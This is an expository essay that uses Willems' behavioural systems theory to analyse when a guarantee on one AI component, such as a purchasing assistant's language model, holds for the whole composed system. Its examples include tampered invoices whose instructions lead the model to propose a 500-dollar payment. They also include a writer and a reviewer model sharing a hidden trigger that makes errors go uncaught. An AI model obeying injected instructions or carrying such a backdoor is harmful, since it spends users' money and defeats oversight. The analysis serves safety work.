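# When a guarantee on one AI component holds for the whole system: an analysis using Willems' behavioural systems theory

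## Composed AI systems and Willems' theory of behaviours

A composed AI system connects one or more AI models with tools, ordinary program code or other models. Examples include coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI, and personal assistants that read a user's messages and act on the user's accounts. Jan Willems developed behavioural systems theory, a branch of mathematical control theory, in the 1980s to describe what physical systems do when they are joined together. In this theory a system is the set of all histories that its laws allow, and joining two systems means keeping only the histories that the laws of both allow. Willems had circuits, water tanks and door closers in mind, but his definitions are not specific to physical systems, so one can try applying them to a product made of language models.

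Suppose a small office uses an AI assistant to make purchases. A document reader turns invoices and price lists into text, a language model reads the text and proposes a purchase, and a payment tool sends the money. A scaffold connects these parts. It is ordinary code that prompts the model, passes on its outputs and decides what runs next. The developers have tested the language model at length and report that it never proposes a purchase of more than 100 dollars. Does it follow that the assistant never spends more than 100 dollars on a purchase?

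It is not obvious that a statement about the model ensures the same for the whole product. The scaffold might send the same proposal to the payment tool twice after a timeout, or the tool might add a delivery charge. In both cases the office overspends even though the statement about the model is still true. The document reader might also produce a kind of text that nobody used in the tests, and then the statement itself may turn out to be false. A guarantee is a statement of this sort that somebody has established about one component by proof or by testing. The office wants to know when a guarantee on a component holds for the whole product.

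Much software now depends on whether a guarantee on one AI component holds for the whole system. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), an empirical study of agentic programs, examines where a program builds a request, calls a language model and acts on the reply. Of the model outputs it covers, 48% reach the program's control flow or its execution, and 71% go only to the program or to other models, so no person reads them first. The program still relies on each reply meeting certain conditions, such as that the tool the model chose was available or that a command is safe to run. These conditions are guaranteed only where the program checks them.

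### Behaviours

Willems starts from something very plain. A phenomenon produces outcomes, and before anyone has studied it, all sorts of outcomes are conceivable. Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, calls the set of all conceivable outcomes the universum. A mathematical description of the phenomenon then rules some of them out, and the subset that remains is the behaviour, which Willems writes as B. (Willems' own word for such a description is "model", which has nothing to do with language models.)

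The first example is a resistor. Two numbers matter, the voltage V across the resistor and the current I through it, so the universum is the plane ℝ² of all pairs (V, I). Ohm's law cuts this down to

B = {(V, I) ∈ ℝ² : V = RI},

where R is the resistance. The behaviour is a straight line through the origin. For a resistor of 10 ohms the pair (5 volts, 0.5 amperes) lies on the line and can happen, while (5 volts, 2 amperes) lies off it and cannot. Willems' phrase for a description of this kind is "an exclusion law".

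This set does not mark the voltage as the cause and the current as the effect. An engineer can impose a voltage and watch the current follow, or impose a current and watch the voltage follow, and the line is the same in both cases. Most engineering courses instead present a system as a box with inputs and outputs. Willems objected that this adds a direction of cause and effect that the physics does not contain.

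*The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* (Rapisarda and Willems, 2006) notes that the sharper the description, the smaller the behaviour, which matters a good deal for safety claims. A guarantee also defines a subset. "The current never exceeds 1 ampere" defines the subset G of the plane containing all pairs with I at most 1, and the guarantee is true of the system exactly when B ⊆ G. It is false for the resistor alone, since the line extends without limit and so includes currents above 1 ampere.

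Most systems have a past and a future, and then a single outcome is a whole history. Willems therefore defines a dynamical system as a triple

Σ = (T, W, B).

T is the time axis, the set of moments under consideration. W is the signal space, the set of values the variables can take at any one moment. A trajectory is a function w from T to W that gives the variables' values at every moment. The universum is now the set of all such functions, written W^T, and the behaviour B is a subset of it. In Newton's second law, T is the real line, each element of W is a position and a force, and B contains every pair of position and force histories in which force equals mass times acceleration at every moment.

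For software, the time axis is the sequence of steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the signal space is a set of messages. A trajectory of the purchasing assistant is then something like a complete log of every document, prompt, reply and payment, in order. The behaviour is the set of all logs that could occur.

Willems' theory can be applied to large language models even though nobody can write down useful equations for them, because a behaviour is a set of trajectories and needs no equations. *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* (Willems, 1997) gives two cases where people specify this set directly. Kepler's laws describe the shape of orbits without a differential equation, and in the theory of formal languages, a grammar determines which strings of symbols are possible. Text is more like the strings in the second case than like the voltage and current in a resistor, which are related by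 an equation.

The drawback of this generality is that a behaviour specifies which trajectories can happen but not how often they do. *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* (Willems, 2005) explicitly sets probabilistic descriptions aside and treats only deterministic ones. A language model draws its replies at random, so anyone who applies the theory to one has to add the probabilities.

### Variables that matter and variables that help

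Descriptions of real systems nearly always contain more variables than anybody cares about. Willems calls the variables that a description is about manifest, and the auxiliary ones latent. Formally one begins with a full behaviour B_full, a set of pairs (w, ℓ) in which w holds the manifest variables and ℓ the latent ones. The manifest behaviour is what is left after forgetting ℓ:

B = {w : there is some ℓ with (w, ℓ) ∈ B_full}.

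Removing the latent variables from the full behaviour is a projection. A trajectory w belongs to the manifest behaviour if there is at least one latent trajectory ℓ for which the pair (w, ℓ) belongs to the full behaviour.

Rapisarda and Willems give the example of a market, where supply and demand for a product both depend on its price. An analyst who wants only the relation between sales and production still has to include the price to explain the mechanism, but can then drop it. In another of Willems' examples, the latent variable is intelligence, which a psychologist finds it useful to suppose when explaining people's test scores.

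The number of latent variables grows quickly once a system has parts. Rapisarda and Willems consider a small circuit with two resistors, a capacitor and an inductor. Its manifest variables are the voltage and current on each of its two outer wires, four in total. Taking the circuit apart produces 24 latent variables, a voltage and a current for each inner terminal. For the purchasing assistant, the documents that come in and the payments that go out are natural manifest variables, while the prompts, intermediate replies and retries are latent. Another analyst could classify them differently. The 100-dollar guarantee is about the proposal, which someone watching only the bank account never sees.

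For the circuit, algebra removes all 24 latent variables and leaves two equations in the four outer ones. This relies on a theorem that when linear differential equations with constant coefficients describe the full behaviour, equations of the same kind also describe the manifest behaviour, and algorithms exist to find them. Willems (2009) states in *System Interconnection* that no such theorem exists for nonlinear systems. The projection still exists as a set, because its definition does not require linearity, but it may have no simple description. Language models are nonlinear, so a developer cannot expect to calculate what the assistant as a whole can do.

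### Connection as variable sharing

If two systems with behaviours B₁ and B₂ have the same variables and time axis, Willems defines their connection as the system whose behaviour is the intersection B₁ ∩ B₂. This intersection contains the trajectories that both systems allow.

Suppose we connect the 10-ohm resistor to an ideal 9-volt battery, whose behaviour is the set of all voltage-current pairs with V = 9. The resistor's line and the battery's line cross only at (9 volts, 0.9 amperes), so this point is the whole behaviour of the connected circuit. The guarantee "never more than 1 ampere", which is false for the resistor alone, is true for this circuit. With a 12-volt battery, the lines cross at 1.2 amperes and the guarantee is false again. An engineer who had tested the resistor only on 9-volt batteries could honestly have reported the 1-ampere guarantee, but it would have been a guarantee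 about the resistor and the battery together. The 100-dollar guarantee on the language model may well be of this kind, since the developers also tested the model in particular surroundings.

Usually two systems share only some of their variables. Let the first system have variables (w₁, c) and behaviour B₁, and the second have variables (c, w₂) and behaviour B₂, where c denotes the shared variables. Their connection is the set of triples (w₁, c, w₂) for which (w₁, c) belongs to B₁ and (c, w₂) belongs to B₂. If we are interested only in w₁ and w₂, we treat c as a latent variable and eliminate it by projection.

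Willems' standard example of why this beats the picture with boxes and arrows is a pair of water tanks. Each tank has two pipes, and at the end of each pipe there is a pressure p and a flow f, counted as positive when water runs into the tank. For the first tank, with water height h₁, the equations are

dh₁/dt = F₁(h₁, p₁₁, p₁₂), f₁₁ = H₁₁(h₁, p₁₁), f₁₂ = H₁₂(h₁, p₁₂),

and the second tank has the same equations with its own height h₂ and its own pressures and flows. Anyone trained in inputs and outputs will read these equations in the same way. Somebody imposes a pressure at the end of a pipe, and the flow follows from that pressure and the height of the water. Pressures are inputs and flows are outputs, for both tanks.

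Then a plumber joins the second pipe of the first tank to the first pipe of the second. At the joint, the pressures are equal, p₁₂ = p₂₁, and whatever leaves one tank enters the other, f₁₂ + f₂₁ = 0. This sets two inputs, the pressures, equal to each other, and two outputs, the flows, equal up to sign. A diagram in which every arrow runs from an output to an input cannot represent this ordinary connection, and Willems notes that Simulink, a widely used simulation program, forbids it. Welding two metal parts together has the same structure, with positions and forces in place of pressures and flows.

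The two laws together give H₁₂(h₁, p) + H₂₁(h₂, p) = 0, where p is the pressure at the joint. This equation contains both water heights, so neither tank determines p by itself. *Modeling Interconnected Systems* (Willems, 2008) uses a flow law in which the flow through a pipe grows with the square root of the pressure difference across it. With that law and two equal pipes, p is halfway between the pressures at the bottoms of the two tanks, and water runs from the fuller tank to the emptier one. The pressure at each pipe could take any value before the tanks were connected, but each tank now restricts what can happen at the other's pipe.

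For the same reason, Willems objected to how mathematicians usually define a dynamical system, as something whose future follows from its present state alone. That definition assumes fixed surroundings, so describing the system requires describing its surroundings too, which Willems called absurd in the 2005 lecture. His example was chaos, which people treat as a property of a system's laws even though it depends just as much on what the system is connected to.

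### Where the theory comes from

Willems traced the approach to a 1979 paper on models for physical systems. He published the main statement of the approach in three parts in *Automatica* in 1986 and 1987, under the title *From Time Series to Linear System*. A two-page conference summary, *Paradigms and Puzzles in Modelling Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 1987), already contains the triple, the latent variables and a suggestion that the framework would suit discrete event systems, which move between distinct states in separate steps, as software does. A longer paper, *Paradigms and puzzles in the theory of dynamical systems*, followed in 1991 and has 827 citations in Scopus.

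Polderman and Willems presented the approach in a textbook, *Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory* (1998), and Willems surveyed it in *The Behavioral Approach to Open and Interconnected Systems*, published in *Control Systems Magazine* in 2007. Large parts of the 2026–27 course at the Dutch Institute of Systems and Control (DISC) still follow the textbook closely, according to the outline of DISC's *Behavioral Systems Theory* (2026).

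The textbook deals with linear systems whose laws do not change over time, and most of the deep theorems are about such systems. Work on other kinds of systems is more relevant to language models. *On Interconnection and Equivalence of Continuous and Discrete Systems*, Julius' 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, defines connection and projection for behaviours in general, then applies them to discrete event systems and to hybrid systems, which mix steps with continuous motion. It treats connecting two systems as synchronising their trajectories. Adam and Dahleh (2019), at MIT, started from variable sharing and developed a more abstract theory of connecting systems. None of this literature is about language models, so applying it to them is an extrapolation, though a fairly mild one as long as it uses only sets, intersections and projections.

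### Language models do have inputs and outputs

Willems liked to say that a physical system is not a signal processor. But a language model is almost a pure signal processor, since it takes in text and outputs text. This raises the question of whether his theory applies to AI systems composed of such models.

Willems grants in the 1997 paper that the input-output structure "is often a must" where logic devices are involved, and gives a physical reason. In an ordinary circuit, one can impose the voltage and get the current, or impose the current and get the voltage. An amplifier does not run backwards, because imposing a voltage on its output does not produce the matching input voltage. A language model resembles the amplifier, since typing a reply into the transcript by hand does not produce the prompt that would have led to it. In *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems*, Willems also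 allows that the input-output view is "perhaps suitable" for signal processing. A critic could therefore say that AI engineers should keep feeding the output of each program to the next, and leave the behavioural approach to people who model physical systems such as water tanks.

The answer is that passing an output to an input is itself a case of sharing a variable. Suppose the document reader, given a document u, can return any text y in a set F(u), and the language model, given a text v, can return any reply z in a set G(v). As behaviours,

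B₁ = {(u, y) : y ∈ F(u)} and B₂ = {(v, z) : z ∈ G(v)}.

Passing the reader's text to the model through the scaffold adds the law v = y. The connected system then contains all triples (u, y, z) with y ∈ F(u) and z ∈ G(y). Eliminating the intermediate text y leaves the pairs (u, z) for which some such y exists. If F and G each return exactly one value, this reduces to z = G(F(u)), one function applied after another, which is exactly the engineers' usual picture. Willems lists setting an input equal to an output as one possible law of connection, alongside the electrical and hydraulic ones, and adds that flow-diagram software supports no other.

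A behavioural description also preserves the distinction between inputs and outputs. According to the 1987 summary, the crucial property of an input is that it is free, meaning that the system does not restrict it. A language model will take any prompt that fits its context window, so the prompt is free, but the reply is not. This can be determined from the set of possible prompt-reply pairs. *Behavioral Systems Theory*, an independent survey by Zerz (2008), describes the general procedure of first treating all variables alike and then deriving the division into inputs and outputs from the system's law.

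The critic is right that for a straight pipeline the behavioural approach mostly changes the notation, but agents are rarely straight pipelines. The model's reply triggers a tool call, and the result goes into the next prompt, so the model's earlier outputs help determine its later inputs. When the developers tested the model by itself, the prompt was a free variable. In the product, the reader, the scaffold, the tool and the model together determine which prompts can occur, much as both tanks determined the pressure at the joint. A guarantee established for certain prompts covers the product only if every prompt that can occur there is one of them.

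One part of the objection survives. Intersection lets each component restrict the other, whereas in software the component that receives a value usually does not restrict the one that sends it. If we describe the payment tool as a system whose trajectories contain only amounts up to 100 dollars, intersection removes every log with a proposal of 150 dollars, as if the tool had stopped the model from proposing that amount. In reality the model writes "150", and the program returns an error or crashes. The description was wrong because it left out what the tool does with an amount it refuses. Julius handles this kind of problem with two extra constraints on connections, one on compatibility and one on which variables are inputs and which are outputs. Anyone who applies the theory to software needs similar constraints.

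### Does safety compose?

People who work on AI agents now openly disagree about the question of the purchasing assistant. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when the capability needs something from each. Spera draws the broad conclusion that an architecture that validates its components one at a time and then combines them "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety", however carefully each component is designed.

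Other work from 2026 builds guarantees that are meant to still hold when components are combined. It uses contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a proof with every tool call and derives guarantees that apply to any agent, while *CONTINUITY* (2026) requires each control's guarantee to cover what the next control assumes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines a component as a set of variables and a set of behaviours over them, which is essentially Willems' definition.

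The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Spera grants that the phenomenon is old, and that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can add up to a harmful one. The contract builders do not claim that a guarantee on a component is enough by itself, so they attach assumptions to it. Willems' field also has at least one clear case of a guarantee that composes. A circuit is passive, roughly, when only a limited amount of energy can be drawn from it, and Willems gives the theorem that passive circuits form a passive circuit however they are connected. So "safety does not compose" cannot be right for every property of every system, and it would be useful to find out what passivity has that "cannot reach the forbidden capability" lacks.

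## Describing a model, a tool and a scaffold as sets of trajectories

To find out whether a guarantee on the purchasing assistant's language model holds for the whole assistant, we first have to describe what each component can do. Willems modelled physical systems in three steps, which he called tearing, zooming and linking. Tearing splits the system into subsystems, zooming describes each subsystem separately, and linking describes the constraints imposed by the connections between them. According to the lecture *Modeling by Tearing and Zooming*, the resulting model must contain the modules (the subsystems), the terminals where they connect, a layout of which terminals are joined, and a choice of manifest variables.

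The assistant's modules are the document reader, the language model, the payment tool and the scaffold. The layout involves only their terminals, not what the modules do, so a developer can draw it before knowing anything about the model. The developer can choose how finely to tear the system, since each module can itself be an arrangement of smaller ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, counts memory and planning modules as parts of the scaffold. If the assistant can store a note and read it back days later, it is better to treat the memory as a separate module, because the note then passes through a terminal and appears in the description.

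For each module, the developer then chooses a time axis, lists the variables and states which trajectories the module allows.

### Choosing the time axis

Each step of a trajectory can be a conversation turn, a tool call or a single token (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). Turns are enough for a guarantee about what the user reads. They are too coarse for a guarantee about money, because the scaffold may call the payment tool several times within one turn, so tool calls are the natural step for the 100-dollar guarantee. Tokens are necessary only when something acts on an unfinished reply, such as a filter that stops the model mid-sentence.

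*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a formal language for agent scaffolds and splits one round of an agent's loop into seven phases: the scaffold calls the model, extracts an action from the reply, looks up the matching tool, calls it, formats the result, writes to memory and checks whether to stop. A description that treats the round as one step can easily leave out the extraction. It would then fail to account for a parser that drops a decimal point and turns a proposal of 50.00 dollars into a payment of 5,000 dollars.

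Julius describes a printer with three events, job, print and feed. Its behaviour consists of the strings that repeat these events in that order, so it excludes any string containing "print, job, feed". The assistant could have a similar rule for propose, approve and pay. Julius also points out that two machines can produce the same strings and still differ in which events are possible at a given moment. Where this matters, the trajectory must also include refusals, such as the payment tool's error message when an amount is too high.

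Counting steps is enough if only one thing happens at a time. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) covers only agents of this kind, which wait for each observation before continuing. If the assistant sends two tool calls at once, its log needs separate events for the start and end of each call, and its behaviour must include every order in which those events can occur. Real time also matters if the scaffold resends a payment after a timeout. For systems that mix a clock with discrete events, Julius uses pairs (t, n), where t is the clock time and n counts the events at that instant. Such a log can record a 30-second wait and several events at the end of it.

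### Which variables to include

A component's variables are everything through which it interacts with another component or the outside world. For a language model, these include much more than the prompt and the reply. The scaffold assembles the prompt from the developers' instructions, the user's request, retrieved text, stored memories and earlier tool results. The model also reads and changes files through its tools. Permissions determine which of its calls succeed, and the version determines which model is replying.

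Willems' theory does not specify which of these quantities to include, so applying it to AI components requires a separate rule. A cautious one is to hold a quantity fixed only if nothing can change it while the guarantee applies, and to state its value in the guarantee.

| Quantity | Treat it as a variable if | Hold it fixed if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the scaffold builds it from a user's words or other data | it is a constant in the released code, as the developers' instructions often are |
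| Retrieved text | people outside the team can write to the source | the team has frozen and checked the collection |
| Memory | one run can read what an earlier run wrote | the scaffold clears it before every run |
| Files | the assistant or another program can edit them | they are read-only throughout |
| Tool results | the tool reads something that changes, such as a price | the answer is a constant, such as the office's address |
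| Permissions | a user or a component can grant new ones during a run | an administrator sets them beforehand and no component can alter them |
| Model version | the provider can replace the model behind the same name | the team runs one fixed copy of the weights |

In the purchasing assistant, the retrieved text has to be a variable because invoices come from suppliers. Files need care when several components can edit them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* only partly formalises safety under composition, because a full formalisation would require a model of how the environment's state changes and a list of the changes that are safe one at a time but unsafe together. In the assistant, one component might update a supplier's bank details in a shared file while another approves an invoice from that supplier. Each step can be harmless by itself, and a description that leaves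 out the file cannot show how the two are connected.

Some of a model's variables, such as the interface to its tools, are easy to miss because they look like mere presentation. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave language models the same actions through either a command line or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that presents tools by name with structured arguments. They held fixed the model, the starting state, the available information, the code that executed the actions, the generation settings and the budget. On a set of household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with the command line and 20.1 with MCP. On a shopping task, it scored 59.5 with the command line and 64.4 with MCP. Of 2,004 pairs of runs, 94.3% diverged at some point, but two runs with the same interface can also diverge, so the scores are more convincing evidence. If the assistant's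 developers rewrite the payment tool's interface after testing the model, they have changed one of the model's variables, even though the tool still does the same thing.

Other users' traffic is also a variable, and it is easy to forget. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how the same prompt can produce different outputs. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and, occasionally, a different word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the effect to batch size after ruling out the usual explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Turning off random sampling does not remove the effect, because the difference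 is in the arithmetic. The lab also released replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size. A team that uses them can drop other users' traffic from its list of variables. Without them, a team has to treat every output that some batch could produce as possible.

A design change can also make a hidden variable partly visible. Under earlier versions of MCP, a tool server could keep a session for each connection, and even the list of tools could vary between connections. The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removes sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the caller passes back as an ordinary argument, so an outside observer can tell from the log that two calls are related. The handle is only a label, however, and the information it refers to is still on the server.

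### Exact rules for code, samples for models

Willems says that a description can come either from basic laws combined with the laws of connection, or from measured data. In a composed AI system, the code of the tools and the scaffold serves as something like their basic laws, while the language model mostly has to be described from data.

Tools often come with a partial description. MCP tools declare schemas for their inputs and outputs, and a proposal that is now final, Model Context Protocol's *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026), bases these schemas on a common language for specifying valid data. A schema might require the payment amount to be a whole number from 0 to 100. Such a schema defines a set of messages, as Willems' theory needs, but it does not relate the output to the input, so a tool that confirms a payment of 50 dollars after sending 80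 can satisfy both its schemas.

The exact rule for a scaffold has to come from its code, because the configuration file may not contain all of it. The file lists the model, the instructions, the tools and the maximum number of steps. Liu checked 835 such configurations from GitHub and found 94.1% of them structurally incomplete, for instance because they had no tool for ending the loop. But only about 54% of the warnings were correct when the checker read the configuration alone, because much of what seemed to be missing was in the accompanying Python code. When the checker read that code too, the figure rose to between 96% and 100% on the samples Liu examined.

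Reading the scaffold's code can reveal rules that hold whatever the model replies. Liu proves that a loop with a limit of n steps stops after at most n rounds, provided that each call to the model or a tool returns. If the assistant's scaffold has a limit of 20 and makes at most one payment per round, it makes at most 20 payments per run.

No such shortcut exists for the model itself. A language model is code too, and its weights and sampling program determine exactly which replies are possible, but nobody can calculate that set for all prompts. Ordinary sampling also gives every token a probability above zero, so strictly speaking any reply is possible unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. When people say that a model "never" does something, they usually mean that the probability is too low to matter.

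Developers therefore have only samples, and how much those reveal depends on the kind of system. For a linear system whose laws do not change over time, trajectories of a sufficient length L form a space of dimension mL + n, where m is the number of inputs and n is the order of the system (roughly, how many numbers it stores). *Soft projections for robust data-driven control* (2026) uses the fact that sufficiently rich, noise-free data determine this whole space. For example, with one input, order 2 and trajectories of length 10, the dimension is 12. Twelve recorded trajectories are enough if none is a weighted sum of the others, because every other trajectory of that length is a weighted sum of those twelve.

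*Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* (2026) relaxes linearity and learns behaviours from data when they form a smooth surface. Text has no such surface to interpolate along, and changing one word of an invoice may change the reply entirely. Ten thousand tests of a language model show that the observed trajectories are possible but do not rule out any others.

### Descriptions that are too large or too small

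We cannot describe language models exactly, so it matters whether a description includes too much or too little. Let B be the true behaviour of a component and D a developer's description of it. D is too large if it contains all of B and something more, and too small if it leaves out part of B.

A small version of the assistant's model makes the difference concrete. A document d is either clean or tampered with, and the proposed payment p is 0, 50 or 500 dollars. Of the six conceivable pairs, suppose the model allows five:

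M = {(clean, 0), (clean, 50), (tampered, 0), (tampered, 50), (tampered, 500)}.

The only pair that cannot happen is (clean, 500). An instruction in a tampered document may or may not lead the model to propose 500 dollars.

Suppose the developers test the model on a thousand clean documents. They see the pairs (clean, 0) and (clean, 50) and take these two as their description of the model. This description is too small, so it supports the false guarantee that the model never proposes 500 dollars. Testing more clean documents would not help, because the missing pairs all involve tampered documents.

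A more cautious developer relies only on the output format, which permits the amounts 0, 50 and 500, and writes down all six pairs. This description is too large to show that a clean document never leads to a payment of 500 dollars, although that is true. Any guarantee that the description does support is still true.

If D contains B and every trajectory in D satisfies a guarantee, then so does every trajectory in B. A proof that something never happens therefore still holds if the description includes extra trajectories, but it can be wrong if the description leaves some out, because one of those may break the guarantee.

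A description can safely support a claim that something can happen if it is too small, but not if it is too large. The two observed pairs prove that the model can propose 50 dollars for a clean document. The six-pair description wrongly suggests that it can propose 500 dollars for one. In practice, many descriptions are probably unsafe for both kinds of claim because they are too large in one place and too small in another. This can happen when someone combines a few logs with assumptions about the rest.

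### Forgetting a shared variable

Descriptions also go wrong when they leave out a variable that two components share. Suppose someone describes the model only by the payments it proposes and forgets the document. This projects M onto p and gives {0, 50, 500}. Suppose also that the documents come from an archive that contains only clean ones. The archive's behaviour, as a set of pairs, is

C = {(clean, 0), (clean, 50), (clean, 500)},

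because the archive restricts the document and not the payment. Its projection onto p is again {0, 50, 500}. Intersecting the two projections leaves all three amounts, so a payment of 500 dollars still seems possible. If we connect the model to the archive first, the intersection of M and C is {(clean, 0), (clean, 50)}, and projecting this gives {0, 50}. The order of the two operations matters.

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, make this failure the centre of their theory. They call whatever one chooses to observe of a system its phenome, and the map that hides the rest a veil. A veil sustains generative effects if the phenome of a connected system can differ from what one gets by combining the phenomes of its parts. For Willems' behaviours, with π for the projection, this means that in general

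π(B₁ ∩ B₂) ≠ π(B₁) ∩ π(B₂).

Even when the two sides differ, the true projected behaviour π(B₁ ∩ B₂) lies inside the intersection π(B₁) ∩ π(B₂). For any visible trajectory w in π(B₁ ∩ B₂), there is, by the definition of projection, a hidden trajectory ℓ for which (w, ℓ) belongs to both B₁ and B₂. Therefore w belongs to both π(B₁) and π(B₂), and so to their intersection.

The converse fails because w can belong to π(B₁) through one hidden trajectory and to π(B₂) through a different one. In the example, the model allows 500 dollars only with a tampered document, and the archive allows it only with a clean one. If each visible trajectory corresponds to a single hidden trajectory across both systems, the two sides are equal. Julius calls a behaviour observable from a projection when the projection never merges two different trajectories. A team can get closer to this condition by logging more,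 such as which document led to each payment.

Projecting out a shared variable therefore makes the description too large, which is safe for proving that something never happens. But this holds only if the description includes what the component does for every value of that variable. A tester who overlooks a variable usually leaves it at one value throughout the tests, which can make the description too small.

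*On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) gives a contagion example in which the separate results for two systems are not enough to predict their combined result. One system is the rule that if A is infected, B becomes infected. The other is the fact that A is infected. Alone, the first system ends with nobody infected and the second with only A infected, but together they end with both infected. The first system's result holds only if nothing outside it infects A. Similarly, Spera's two agents reach a forbidden capability together, though neither reaches it alone.

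### A writer and a reviewer with the same base model

A common design has one language model write something and another review it. Suppose both are versions of the same base model, which has a hidden flaw. When a certain phrase appears in the task, the writer makes an error and the reviewer misses errors. Without the phrase, both work correctly. Let t record whether the phrase is absent or present, a whether the writer's work is correct or wrong, and b whether the reviewer works or fails.

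The writer's law is that a = "wrong" exactly when t = "present", and it leaves b free. The reviewer's law is that b = "fails" exactly when t = "present", and it leaves a free. Developers who do not know about the trigger describe each component without t, so they find that the writer can be correct or wrong and the reviewer can work or fail, which gives four combinations. In the joined system both laws refer to the same t, so only two combinations remain. Either the writer is correct and the reviewer works, or the writer is wrong and the reviewer fails.

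| Writer | Reviewer | Separate descriptions | Joined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | works | possible | possible, without the trigger |
| correct | fails | possible | impossible |
| wrong | works | possible | impossible |
| wrong | fails | possible | possible, with the trigger |

The two combinations are among the four, as the proof requires. But the claim that the reviewer can catch the writer's error no longer holds, because it requires a wrong writer together with a working reviewer. The separate descriptions allow that combination but the joined system does not, so this reviewer never catches this writer's errors. This can happen even if each developer tested honestly and found that the writer is sometimes wrong and that the reviewer catches errors planted by someone else.

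The separate descriptions do not support any false claim that something never happens. They include the case in which the writer is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, so nobody could use them to prove that no error gets through. But a team adds a reviewer because it can catch errors, and a description that is too large cannot establish that it can.

Real writers also make mistakes without the trigger, so the joined system allows three combinations, including a wrong writer with a working reviewer. The claim then holds in part, because the reviewer can catch some errors, but it still misses every error that occurs with the trigger. Finding out how often models from one base fail together requires measurement and probabilities.

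Adam and Dahleh stress that generative effects depend on what one chooses to hide, and that a veil that hides nothing has no such effects. For the writer and the reviewer, this means keeping t in both descriptions. Developers who don't know what the trigger is can still record that the two components share a base model, and with it an unknown variable that may affect both. This gives them a reason to test the reviewer on errors this writer makes, instead of on errors they planted themselves.

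## Connecting the components and checking what carries over

Once every component of the purchasing assistant has a description, a mechanical procedure gives the behaviour of the whole. Willems represents the layout as a graph whose points are components and whose edges are connected terminals. A terminal still open to the outside world is a leaf, an edge with a component at only one end. The variables on the leaves are called manifest, and those on the other edges latent. The procedure finds every combination of values that satisfies all the component descriptions and connection rules, then projects onto the leaves, keeping only the values of the manifest variables.

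Suppose the reader, the model and the payment tool form a chain, and the scaffold only passes values along it. The reader turns a document d into a text y, which is clean if d is clean and tampered if d is tampered. The model receives a text v and proposes a payment p, and its behaviour M still contains every pair (v, p) except (clean, 500). The tool receives a request r and pays an amount e equal to r. The scaffold adds two connection rules, v = y and r = p.

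These six variables have 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 conceivable combinations of values. The reader allows two pairs (d, y), the model five pairs (v, p) and the tool three pairs (r, e), so 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 combinations satisfy all three descriptions. In 25 of these, a value changes on its way from one component to the next, which the scaffold's rules forbid. The other five remain, and projecting them onto d and e gives

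{(clean, 0), (clean, 50), (tampered, 0), (tampered, 50), (tampered, 500)}.

The assistant can therefore pay 500 dollars for a tampered document. As in the archive example, the projection has to come last, or the result would also contain (clean, 500).

### Synchronising automata

A real assistant runs for many steps, so its trajectories are strings of events. An automaton compactly describes a set of strings. It has states, one of which is the start, and arrows between them labelled with events. Its language is the set of strings one can spell by following arrows from the start.

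Julius connects two automata with the same events by synchronising them. Each state of the joint automaton is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and an event can happen only if both automata can perform it in their current states. Julius proves that the language of the joint automaton is the intersection of the two languages, so two programs that move in lockstep are a case of Willems' intersection. When the joint automaton produces a string, it passes through a series of pairs of states. The first states of these pairs form a run of the first automaton and the second states form a run of the second, so the string belongs to both languages. Conversely, if both automata can produce a string, pairing the states they visit at each step gives a run of the joint automaton.

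Julius illustrates the theorem with a data buffer that holds one item. The event "write" stores an item and "pop" takes it out. A second write before a pop leads to an error state, so the strings that end in an error include "write, write" and "write, pop, write, write". Julius connects the buffer first to a well-behaved user, who always pops after writing. This user's language has no string in common with the buffer's error strings, so the error cannot occur. An arbitrary user, who writes and pops in any order, has a language that contains every string, so all the error strings remain. Like the resistor's 1-ampere limit, freedom from overflow depends on both the component and what it is connected to.

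When components share only some of their events, as most do, Julius synchronises only the shared events and lets each automaton perform the others by itself. In one of his examples, a production line has the events arrival, wait, process and output, while a machine on the line has process, wait and ready. The line by itself allows any batch to wait before processing. Once the two are connected, the first batch must go straight to processing, because the machine starts ready and can wait only after it has processed something. The machine therefore restricts what can follow the first arrival, even though arrival is not one of its events.

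### Guarantees that hold in all surroundings

Nobody can list every combination for a real assistant, because its documents and replies can be almost any text. But some guarantees on a component carry over to the whole system without this calculation. They concern the component's open behaviour, which is the set of trajectories it can produce in any surroundings. The open behaviour of Julius's buffer includes the error strings, and the model's is all of M.

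Let B be the open behaviour of a component, and let P be the set of trajectories that have some property, such as never proposing more than 100 dollars. Let S be the full behaviour, before projection, of any system that contains the component. For a trajectory w in S, let π(w) be what is left of w when we keep only the component's variables. The preservation theorem is:

If B ⊆ P, then π(w) ∈ P for every w in S.

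A trajectory w belongs to S only if it satisfies the description of every component, so π(w) belongs to B, which lies inside P. This holds however the other components behave, even if they are adversarial, because they can only remove trajectories from S.

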